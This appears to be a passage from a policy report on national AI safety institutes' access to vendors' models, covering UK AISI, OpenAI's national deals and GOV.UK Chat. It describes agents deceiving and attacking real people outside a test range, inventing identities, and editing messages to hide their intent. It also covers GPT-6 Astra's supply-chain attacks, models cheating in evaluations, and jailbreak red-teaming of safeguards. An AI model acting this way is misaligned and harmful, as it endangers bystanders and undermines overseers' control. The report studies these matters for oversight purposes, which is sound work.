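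These clauses protect rival bidders but do not change the institute's position. DSIT could run a fair tender and still be reluctant to publish bad news about the winner's model. The clauses also have less force when a vendor gives its product away. Kirkwood cites a Guardian report in which a government source said that an earlier Google Cloud offer had not gone out to tender because no money was changing hands.

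A better defence is that companies are more likely to give the institute access if they know the government and want to work with it. Kyle defended his contacts on similar grounds after the trade body UKAI complained that he favoured big technology firms. He said he had met technology companies 28 times in six months and would "not apologize" because "that is my job", according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*. In May 2026 a minister praised UK AISI in the Commons as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the leading AI companies, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

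Good relations probably help, but there is little evidence that the memoranda did. The three companies that Narayan named in July 2026 as supplying models before release all have a memorandum, but the same three had promised Sunak early access in June 2023, long before the Sovereign AI unit existed. Comparing the access they give with the access xAI and Meta give would help separate the two explanations, but ministers decline to make that comparison possible.

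Some evidence suggests that the institute is still willing to embarrass its department's partners. In September 2026, 14 months after OpenAI signed, UK AISI published a finding that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Neither Kahn nor Kirkwood cites a result that ministers softened or withheld. This is only limited evidence in the institute's favour, since outsiders would not know about a suppressed result.

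The dependence on companies also predated the partnerships. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reported that many evaluators thought current practice suited companies better than it suited the public or regulators. Moving UK AISI to a different ministry would not change that.

The government moved UK AISI in July 2026, when a new prime minister broke up DSIT. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, UK AISI went to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that the Cabinet Office and the business department now share control of the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in domestic firms. But UK AISI is still in the same department as the government's work on adopting AI, and that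 department now also has a taskforce meant to unlock AI's potential for growth.

Onwurah raised a related conflict on 4 September 2026. Matt Clifford, who had told her committee's predecessor in 2023 that companies could walk away from their testing promises, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest" and asked Narayan what safeguards the government had put in place. She did not accuse UK AISI of anything in the letter, but she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer.

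## Who tests the models supplied through national programmes, 2025 to 2026

Britain's institute was already testing the companies' models when Britain signed its memoranda. A government without such an institute depends on the terms of its agreement and on tests that others run. Governments have signed several such agreements under OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI (2025) launched on 7 May 2025.

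### Whose evaluation OpenAI promises

Under the programme, OpenAI offers to help a country build data centres, to provide its citizens with a customised ChatGPT, and to raise a national start-up fund with local investors. In return, the country invests in Stargate, OpenAI's project to build very large data centres. OpenAI says it will do this "in coordination with the US government".

Ten days after the launch, OpenAI added a link to a short paper on security, in which it writes that "each deployment of new models will undergo risk evaluation prior to deployment". It does not name the evaluator, but this is almost certainly OpenAI itself. In the preceding sentence, OpenAI warns that some advanced models may carry risks that make them unsuitable for "certain deployment environments" under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for judging when a model's abilities have become dangerous.

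The wording also suggests that the evaluation is narrow. Most of the paper is about protecting OpenAI's models from thieves, disloyal staff and compromised suppliers, and the evaluation seems meant to decide whether a model is too risky to run in a particular place. On that reading, a country could fail because its data centre is poorly guarded, while a chatbot could pass despite giving the country's citizens wrong advice about benefits.

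OpenAI gives the host country no part in testing the models. It also states that "no individual or entity" will gain access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. The rule is meant to prevent theft and can hardly apply to ordinary use of ChatGPT, but it would apply to a national institute that wanted more access than a customer has. The US government does have a role, since OpenAI says it is in contact with American officials about these partnerships, including those who oversee export controls. The only commitment OpenAI attributes to partner countries is to invest in Stargate in the United States.

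The British and American institutes test OpenAI's models before release by sending them questions, which does not require OpenAI to hand over the weights. The risk of theft therefore doesn't explain why other countries' institutes could not do the same. That risk does give OpenAI a good reason to keep control of the weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards, and a host government might be the one to steal them.

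### Four national deals

Eleven countries had signed up with OpenAI by January 2026, each under a differently structured deal, according to *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI and Reuters describe the four deals below without mentioning any right for the host country to test anything.

| Country | What the deal provides | In the institutes' network when it began in November 2024? |
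|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Data centre, ChatGPT nationwide, tools for government and other sectors | No |
| Norway | Data centre, with OpenAI as its first customer | No |
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu for schools and universities, with a localised version in development | Only through the European Union |
| Chile | Advice on adopting AI, training for civil servants, support for start-ups | No |

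Membership of the network is only a rough guide to whether a country can test models, because a capable testing body can be outside it. Public announcements may also omit agreed terms. The British memoranda contain little about how much access UK AISI has, and one of these four governments may also have agreed testing terms in private.

**United Arab Emirates.** OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, the programme's first deal, later in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company would work with the Emirati firm G42, Oracle, Nvidia and others on a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". The site could provide computing capacity within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. Many of those people live in countries outside the deal, whose governments would have even less claim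 to test what the site runs.

In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts of Stargate in the UAE were still due by the end of the year, but it was unclear how far work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Iranian strikes had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. The site shows why a host government might have something to add when OpenAI evaluates whether a place is safe enough for a particular model, since Emirati officials know things about the site that OpenAI does not.

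**Norway.** Reuters reported that OpenAI was working with other companies to build a data centre in Norway and become its first customer, buying computing capacity there. It did not describe any model for Norwegian schools or ministries. Norway may therefore host some of OpenAI's most valuable property without having better access to it than other countries. The location of the machines affects which courts and police can reach them, but testing still depends on what the model's owner allows.

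**Estonia.** Of the four, Estonia has the most outside scrutiny of the AI its citizens use. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that ChatGPT Edu had reached more than 30,000 students, educators and researchers there in its first year. The University of Tartu and Stanford University are working with OpenAI to study how ChatGPT Edu affects the learning of 20,000 students over time. In a May update, OpenAI (2026) committed to publishing the findings. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, the national programme behind the rollout, says the programme is studying both the risks and the benefits of AI in classrooms.

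This research is a serious check on whether students learn more or less, although OpenAI is a partner in it as well as the vendor. It would not normally show whether a 16-year-old can talk the chatbot out of its safeguards, or whether the Estonian version describes the Soviet occupation differently from the global one. Somebody would have to test for those directly. OpenAI begins student access in secondary schools with small pilots, developed with local leaders "to ensure safety and alignment with local curricula", but it does not describe what anyone checks during them.

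OpenAI's results from other education partners mostly measure take-up and satisfaction. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey reported higher productivity. These figures may help a ministry decide whether to renew a licence, but they do not measure safety.

Estonia can also turn to the EU's AI Office, but a school chatbot in one small member state is unlikely to be a priority for it.

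**Chile.** OpenAI announced its deal with Chile on 17 November 2026. The deal has the clearest published terms of the four, and they commit the parties to very little. The science ministry and OpenAI signed a memorandum to "explore" using AI in the ministry's own administration, which could include help from OpenAI with adopting new models. According to OpenAI, the two sides will agree on access to technology separately, and the memorandum contains no promise to invest or buy. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) describes the memorandum as non-binding.

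The parties promise "appropriate safeguards for privacy, information security and responsible use", but do not say who would check them. Training for civil servants may cover how to check a model's outputs, which would help staff catch individual mistakes. It would not replace a test before the ministry adopts the model, because a civil servant sees one answer at a time and may never notice that the model regularly gets one kind of question wrong. Chile can still ask for such a test, because a joint task force has yet to agree a work plan with milestones and measures of success, and the ministry could make testing by a Chilean body one of them.

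### What OpenAI will change for a country

Estonia's localised version is subject to the localisation policy that OpenAI published in February 2026. The policy builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Some of the rules apply wherever OpenAI's models run. No country can have a version that enables terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or that people use to manipulate the public or weaken civic participation.

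OpenAI makes stronger commitments for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Among other things, it commits to letting localisation affect tone but not the balance of facts, and to telling users when the law has required it to leave something out. Each affected answer must state the type of information removed and the reason, but not the information itself. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it has added.

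The policy's stronger commitments are limited to consumer products, so they do not clearly cover a chatbot that a ministry builds on an OpenAI model and provides itself. Other parts of the Model Spec may still apply, and the ban on persecution and mass surveillance certainly does. But a citizen using an official chatbot could not assume from this policy that it would disclose omissions.

In ChatGPT, the notices let any user see some of the changes. If no notice appears, the user cannot tell whether OpenAI removed nothing or the notice failed. A tester could find out by comparing the local and global versions, as in the housing example, and having people who know the country's politics judge the answers without knowing which version produced them.

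Even then, testers and OpenAI might disagree about what counts as a change of tone. If the local version calls a ruler's treatment of his critics "firm" and the global version calls it "repressive", but both give the same dates and arrests, OpenAI might regard the difference as one of tone, though the critics would not. Under the policy, OpenAI makes that judgement. It describes the process for refining its rules as "whole-of-OpenAI", informed by what its teams hear from people around the world.

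OpenAI mentions no outside test of the localised version in its 2026 posts on Estonia, though a ministry or university may have run one. UK AISI would be unlikely to do this kind of work even in Britain, because Kyle removed bias and freedom of speech from its priorities in 2025. Such a test would be most useful for the Emirati chatbot that was reportedly meant to reflect the monarchy's political line, but a local institute might find that result the hardest to publish.

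### How the government tested GOV.UK Chat

Britain has two Claude-based assistants for GOV.UK, the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions. It has been open to users of the GOV.UK app since March 2026. Anthropic is helping to build a separate assistant for job seekers. Most of the published testing concerns GOV.UK Chat.

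*DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), an official record from the Government Digital Service, describes how the system worked in autumn 2025. Software first rejected any question that contained something like an email address or a card number. Claude then classified the question and decided how to respond. For a genuine question about government services, the system searched an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into some 700,000 passages, and gave Claude the passages closest in meaning to the question. Claude used them to write an answer with links to the sources. A language model checked the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice before the user saw it.

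GDS did not train Claude further, so here the country used the vendor's global model inside a system that civil servants designed. As with the invented housing chatbot, the testers had to examine the whole system. GDS ran it in its own cloud account, so it could let them do this without asking Anthropic.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) did its own accuracy testing. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) describes automated tests, in which a language model grades answers against reference answers, and reviews by subject experts from several departments. The share of accurate answers rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026). To pass, an answer had to meet every requirement for published GOV.UK content, and many of the failures answered only part of the question.

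In the first weeks after the app launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, and GDS said that performance matched the pilot. At a 10% failure rate, several hundred answers would have fallen short even if only half of those questions were within the chatbot's scope.

GDS brought in others to attack the safeguards, including UK AISI and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools. Hargrove (2026) writes in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* that GDS worked with UK AISI on "thorough safety checks" before the launch. The October 2025 record has the most specific account of the result. UK AISI and a separate IT security check both found the chatbot resilient overall, and both findings came with a warning that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak would fail. In the record, GDS does not give the number of attacks, the success rate or how long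 UK AISI spent.

GDS also counted 508 jailbreak attempts by users during the pilots and reports that the safeguards stopped all of them. If those attempts were typical, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of about one in 170. The users' attempts were probably easier to stop than an expert's would be. GDS could only count attempts that it recognised, so a successful attack that looked like an ordinary question might be missing from the total.

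GOV.UK Chat does better on the four questions than any of OpenAI's national deals. UK AISI took part and tested the product, rather than a description of it, before release. The remaining doubt is whether it tested the final version or an earlier one, which Hargrove does not say. The October record covers a four-week trial on Claude Sonnet 4 for up to 2,000 people, five months before the app launch, and GDS designed the system so that it could switch to newer models.

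Future changes will raise the same problem. GDS has considered showing users the start of an answer while Claude is still writing the rest, because the average wait was 10.7 seconds. It says this would require redesigning some of the safeguards. A check on the finished answer comes too late if the user has already read part of it, so UK AISI's earlier findings would not cover the new design.

### Anthropic's assistant for job seekers

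DSIT chose Anthropic in January 2026 to help build and pilot the other, more ambitious assistant, starting with people looking for work. Anthropic describes it as "agentic", meaning it can take steps towards a goal as well as answer questions. It would guide people through government processes, direct them to services and remember earlier conversations, although users could control what it remembers or opt out. Anthropic's engineers are working alongside GDS staff so that the government can eventually maintain the system without them.

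In the same announcement, Anthropic says it works with UK AISI "to test and evaluate our models" and that the results inform how the public sector uses Claude. This describes the institute's general work on Claude, and Anthropic does not say that UK AISI has tested or will test the assistant.

There may not yet be much to test. The assistant's pilot was due to begin later in 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, and in July GDS was still "exploring" agentic AI for the GOV.UK app (Cummings, 2026, *GOV.UK app*). A search found no published test of the assistant and no news that its pilot had begun, though a test or pilot could exist without having been announced.

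The tests of GOV.UK Chat would be a poor substitute for testing an assistant for job seekers. GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions, takes no action for the user and refuses questions that contain obvious personal details. The assistant would have to handle details of a person's work history and circumstances, and it could send someone to the wrong service or carry an old mistake into a new conversation. UK AISI would need to test it with invented job seekers over several weeks of use, and with simulated versions of the services behind it. DSIT could arrange this without new access from Anthropic, since the government is the customer and has its own engineers on the project.

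### National models built on open weights

GDS could have used an open-weight model. When a reader of its blog asked why it had not, Sam Dub, the lead product manager, replied that the team had tried several options, including open-source models, and had chosen the most accurate one that was fast enough. Because GDS chose Claude, UK AISI can test GOV.UK Chat with GDS's permission but needs Anthropic's permission to examine the model itself in any depth.

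An institute would not need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, such as one in Nvidia's Nemotron family. It can run the model on its own computers as many times as it can afford, and it can train away the refusals instead of asking for a helpful-only version. It can also keep an unchanged copy to test again when better methods appear, whereas the vendor of a closed model can withdraw the version that the institute tested.

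If a national developer builds on Nemotron and publishes its own weights, the institute can compare the national model directly with Nvidia's original. If the original refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in the national language and the national model refuses 70, the further training has probably weakened the safeguards. The institute can then warn the developer without guessing what the training contained. An outsider comparing two versions of ChatGPT can see a similar gap but cannot inspect the models to find the cause.

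Open weights let an institute test a model only after release, and once Nvidia has published a model, nobody can recall the copies. To test earlier, the institute has to ask the developer, as it would with a closed model. A domestic company, such as a developer of South Korea's home-grown models, may be more receptive than Nvidia.

Testing the weights also leaves out whatever a ministry builds around the model. To test the finished service, the institute would need the ministry's cooperation, as UK AISI needed cooperation from GDS.

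The research for this section did not cover whether any institute has tested a national model built on Nemotron, so the lack of an example is not evidence that none has. Institutes would be free to download such a model, but they might lack the staff or computing power to test it. Japan's institute originally planned to rely on other countries' evaluations. An institute in that position gains little from the freedom to download a model unless someone else has tested it or the government pays for people who can.

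## What the UK institute's access produced, 2025 to September 2026

UK AISI has probably had more access to the leading American models than any other national institute outside the United States, so its results are the best guide to what such access is worth to a country that buys its AI from abroad. Apart from its checks on GOV.UK Chat, the institute has mostly tested models that vendors sell, or plan to sell, to everyone, and none of its main results from 2025 and 2026 is about a version made for Britain.

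The total number of models the institute has tested is unclear. It reported 16 in its first year, but there is no later total in UK AISI's catalogue of its own posts, which runs to late October 2026. At least 20 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra, appear in its posts from November 2025 to September 2026 on cyber and alignment testing. The total is a poor measure of access because three of these (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3) are open-weight models that the institute could have tested without asking anyone, and several others were already on sale.

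### Safeguard tests with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a description of their work with the institute. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* contains no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts, so most of the public information comes from the companies whose models were tested.

The institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the company released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user, and three months before it released GPT-5. Its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer many harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only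 versions of the models, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also disabled individual protections so the testers could examine one layer at a time, and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again. The two teams met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to train its filters further. OpenAI found tests of the whole product especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that let harmful material through without alerting its moderation system.

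Narayan's figure of "dozens" of fixed problems at each company is larger than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's covers only the 2025 work on biological safeguards. Both could be right, and neither the minister nor the companies have published a list that would settle it.

With only customer access, this work would have been much slower and perhaps impossible. OpenAI relays the institute's view that, by the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably lose the account. A tester with an ordinary account would have lost it too. OpenAI adds that some of the faults would have been much harder to find without the privileged access. Those faults were therefore less urgent than the number of reports might suggest. Even so, a patient attacker can open new accounts, and it was better for OpenAI to hear about the faults from the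 institute.

Anthropic similarly had the British and American institutes test its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. It supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, along with design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the filters' live scores. The teams spoke daily during critical phases. Anthropic lists five kinds of vulnerability, most of them ways to hide a harmful exchange from the filters. It patched some, and for one it restructured its safeguards because a narrow repair would have left similar attacks open.

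Anthropic doesn't separate UK AISI's findings from CAISI's. A full separation may not be possible, because NIST describes CAISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as done in partnership with UK AISI. OpenAI does credit CAISI alone with finding a pair of faults in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Both companies chose what to publish, and neither describes a report on which it declined to act. The institute's own measure of progress is more useful. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.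 That increase helps a company deter casual misuse but would hardly hinder a hostile state, and the companies might have made some of the gains without the institute.

### The Last Ones

The testers evaluate safeguards by measuring how hard it is to make a model misbehave. UK AISI uses its cyber ranges to assess how much damage the model could do without safeguards.

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network. The model starts with a foothold and has to reach a protected internal database and steal the data. This takes 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and reports that the model works in a loop of reasoning and action, with a standard set of hacking tools and up to 100 million tokens (the fragments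 of words that a model reads and writes). The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In separate puzzles that test one skill at a time, Mythos Preview solved expert-level problems 73% of the time. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control systems. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warns against reading much into that failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the industrial part.

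In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time even if both had a true success rate of 45%. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the model had improved, since no model had finished that range before.

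The institute says that the range has no defenders watching it, lacks security tools that many real companies use, and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network once someone had let it in, but not whether it could do the same to a well-defended one. However, the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

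Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos after critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. It records the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair point against the more dramatic claims about Mythos. It is a weaker objection to the institute's result, which concerned what a model could do when directed by an attacker and without filters, because OpenAI did not sell GPT-5.5 without filters.

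The institute also tracks a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but it is unclear by how much because they were near the limit of what the test could measure. Only six tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight token limit. UK AISI has since built harder cyber ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

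A customer could not have produced these figures when the institute did. UK AISI describes the April work as pre-deployment testing, and it normally tests with the developer's cyber filters switched off. Continued access mattered as much as early access, because the April figure was already too low for the version Anthropic had by May. An institute that tested the model only once would have gone on advising its government with the older number.

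### The runs of 25 to 28 July 2026

In late July the institute compared one of its existing cyber ranges with a new one. It ran seven models on them in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters off and an open internet connection so that the agents could download tools. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated network, but in 10 runs they also acted against real people and organisations.

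| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent deceptive messages to real people and left notes for other agents working on the same challenge. Some of those agents later found and used the accounts it had created.

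Because of those shared accounts, the runs were not independent, so they do not show that Mythos 5 does this in about a fifth of cases. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained line of activity. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

The institute's security staff noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. Within an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. It had been going on for up to three days because nobody had built monitoring to watch these tests as they ran.

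UK AISI gives several causes for the agent going outside the range. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions made it look impossible to solve by legitimate means. In other runs, though, the agent had all it needed and still went outside the range. OpenAI says the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but didn't explain what they were allowed to do with the open internet. The institute accepts that this may have contributed.

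Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with unrestricted internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. The institute partly agrees, writing that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had a warning a week earlier, when it published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

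However, the conditions can't be the whole explanation. Five other models went through the same exercise with no recorded actions of this kind, and GPT-5.6 Sol acted this way in only one run of 35. The two models that misbehaved were either more inclined to do so or better able to, and the published counts can't show which. The institute is also unsure to what extent the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were part of the exercise.

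UK AISI says neither model is on sale in the configuration it tested. A customer who gave Mythos 5 the same task would have run into Anthropic's filters and learned little about how the model pursues a hard goal without them. The institute argues that this behaviour matters because harm may come from agents working inside laboratories or with privileged access, where the filters may be off. That summer, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

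The access also created the danger, because a British government body exposed strangers, without their consent, to a foreign company's model with its protections removed. The institute has since promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that every task can be solved as intended. It also told GitHub, where most of this happened, and planned an outside review by METR. Private testers have made comparable mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, accidentally gave agents internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were meant to attack.

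### GPT-6 Astra before release

UK AISI used what it had learned in July to test whether OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, would attack targets outside its instructions to finish a security task. It ran the model in a simulation that included an imitation of the internet, with open-source projects and developers the model could contact. The cyber filters were off again, but this time nothing the model did could reach a real person.

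Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and commented from fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

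Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is relevant to any ministry that plans to let an agent work inside its systems, where automatic replies are common and a person may not be reading the requests.

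The institute regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, since a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. Nobody can say whether such a model would attack more freely because it believes nothing is real or behave better because it suspects a test. Simulation awareness is also hard to prevent. In an exercise the institute reported in April 2026, an open-source agent inside one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures. After reading the transcripts and comparing them with earlier incidents, the institute thinks it possible that Astra would attempt in the real world what it did in the simulation.

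OpenAI's own results contrast with UK AISI's. In its safety overview, OpenAI says that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. Socket also points out that OpenAI described outside tests with findings like UK AISI's in Astra's system card, the technical safety document published with a model, but left them out of the launch announcement.

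Both sets of results may be accurate. A model can learn to respect limits in situations like those in its training and still ignore them in new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is consistent with this. Six days after publication, the company added a note saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Anyone who read only the launch announcement would have believed the new model was simply better behaved than the old one. A government deciding whether to give Astra access to its computers would have needed the institute's test, or at least the system card, to know otherwise.

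With ordinary customer access, the institute could have run this test only after release and with OpenAI's filters in place. Because the filters are meant to block this kind of attack, the figure would presumably have been much lower. That lower figure would be the right one for estimating today's risk to the public, but the figure the institute obtained is better for judging how much depends on the filters. The institute recommends that users also consider isolating and monitoring the model, though it cautions that both measures could become less reliable as models get better at escaping isolation.

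### What outside testers need

The companies' accounts support Charnock and colleagues' case for deeper access and longer testing. Anthropic found that testers with deeper access discovered more sophisticated weaknesses, and that teams who kept working with it found more complex ones than a single evaluation would. Companies have commercial reasons to keep access narrow, so their evidence for broadening it deserves some weight. Even so, most of the access they gave was what Charnock and colleagues call black-box, although providing the filters' live scores went a little further.

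UK AISI's cyber testing requires a large allowance of tokens, which access agreements rarely mention. At 100 million tokens an attempt, ten attempts at The Last Ones could use up to a billion. The institute reported in July 2026 that raising the token limit changed how capable the models appeared, how difficult the tasks they could solve were, and how fast the field seemed to be improving. A vendor could therefore give a foreign institute its newest model, with safeguards off and weeks to test it, and still get a reassuring result by keeping the allowance small. Ordinary limits on customers' use might have the same effect, even if the vendor didn't intend it.

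The July incident showed that the testers' own systems also have to be good enough. A vendor could reasonably refuse safeguards-off access to an institute with no live monitoring, and smaller institutes may find it harder to provide that monitoring than to meet the legal requirements. Even UK AISI was still describing unfinished security work on 1 October 2026.

### Whether any finding changed a release

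The safeguard tests led to product changes. OpenAI strengthened its biological safeguards while preparing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic changed its filters before and after releasing the models they protect. The companies decided which reports to act on and how. It is harder to judge how much these changes depended on the institute, because someone else might have found some of the same faults. OpenAI put more than 5,000 hours into testing its biological safeguards across three campaigns, with several outside partners.

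There is no public evidence that any company delayed a release because of something UK AISI found. OpenAI says its safeguard work with the institute was a continuing collaboration rather than a check tied to an individual launch. That improves the testing, because the work doesn't have to fit into the week before a release, but it also means there was no fixed point at which a bad result would stop a release.

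The closest thing to a delay was one OpenAI imposed on itself in the summer of 2026, when it paused a large training run after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and said that preparing Astra for release had also required stronger protections against cyber abuse and unauthorised actions. OpenAI wrote the requirements and judged when it had met them. UK AISI's July runs may have influenced OpenAI, since one of them involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but the incident that clearly mattered was the Hugging Face break-in.

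Astra is the hardest case to reconcile with the hope that pre-release testing will slow releases. OpenAI's system card was out on 3 September, the day the company began releasing the model, and it described simulated supply-chain attacks of the kind the institute had found, so OpenAI probably knew about the behaviour when it went ahead. The institute published its own account on 28 September. OpenAI's decision could be defensible, because the version on sale has filters meant to prevent the attacks. The institute had no power to delay the launch, and Help Net Security does not report that it asked for a delay.

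Test findings can be useful to a government even when they don't stop a release. UK AISI shares its cyber results with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending themselves. After the Mythos tests, those organisations were warned to apply security updates, control access and keep proper logs. That advice would help a hospital or council defend itself against an attack using any model.

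## Agreements in Japan, Singapore, Australia and elsewhere, 2025 to 2026

Britain negotiated access company by company and had a large technical staff to use it. Governments in Asia and the Pacific started later, with fewer resources. Japan and Australia have signed agreements with Anthropic that provide more clearly for sharing information than for access to models. Singapore has mostly run tests that need little help from a vendor. India announced an institute in January 2025 that, according to one account, still could not test anything in autumn 2026.

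### Japan's memorandum with Anthropic

Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The institute itself was the party to the agreement, whereas in Britain a minister signed for the government. According to the institute's official summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two agreed to exchange information and best practice on how companies evaluate the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI models. They also agreed to keep discussing trends in AI and to support work on tools and benchmarks that other countries could use.

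The exchange covers how companies test their own models. It could help Japanese staff judge whether Anthropic's published results are credible, and perhaps copy its methods. It would not give them a model to test, and the summary contains nothing about access to one, before or after release.

When Anthropic announced its Australian agreement in April 2026, it compared it to its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, "where early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view. This could mean that the Japanese institute also receives models before release, on terms that the summary leaves out. But the sentence would also be true if only the American and British institutes got early access and the Japanese institute got only technical information.

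It is also unclear whether Japan's agreement with OpenAI gives the institute any access, or whether the institute has tested the models that Japanese ministries use. These gaps do not necessarily mean that there has been no access or testing, since UK AISI had far more access than the British memoranda mention.

### Australia's agreements with vendors

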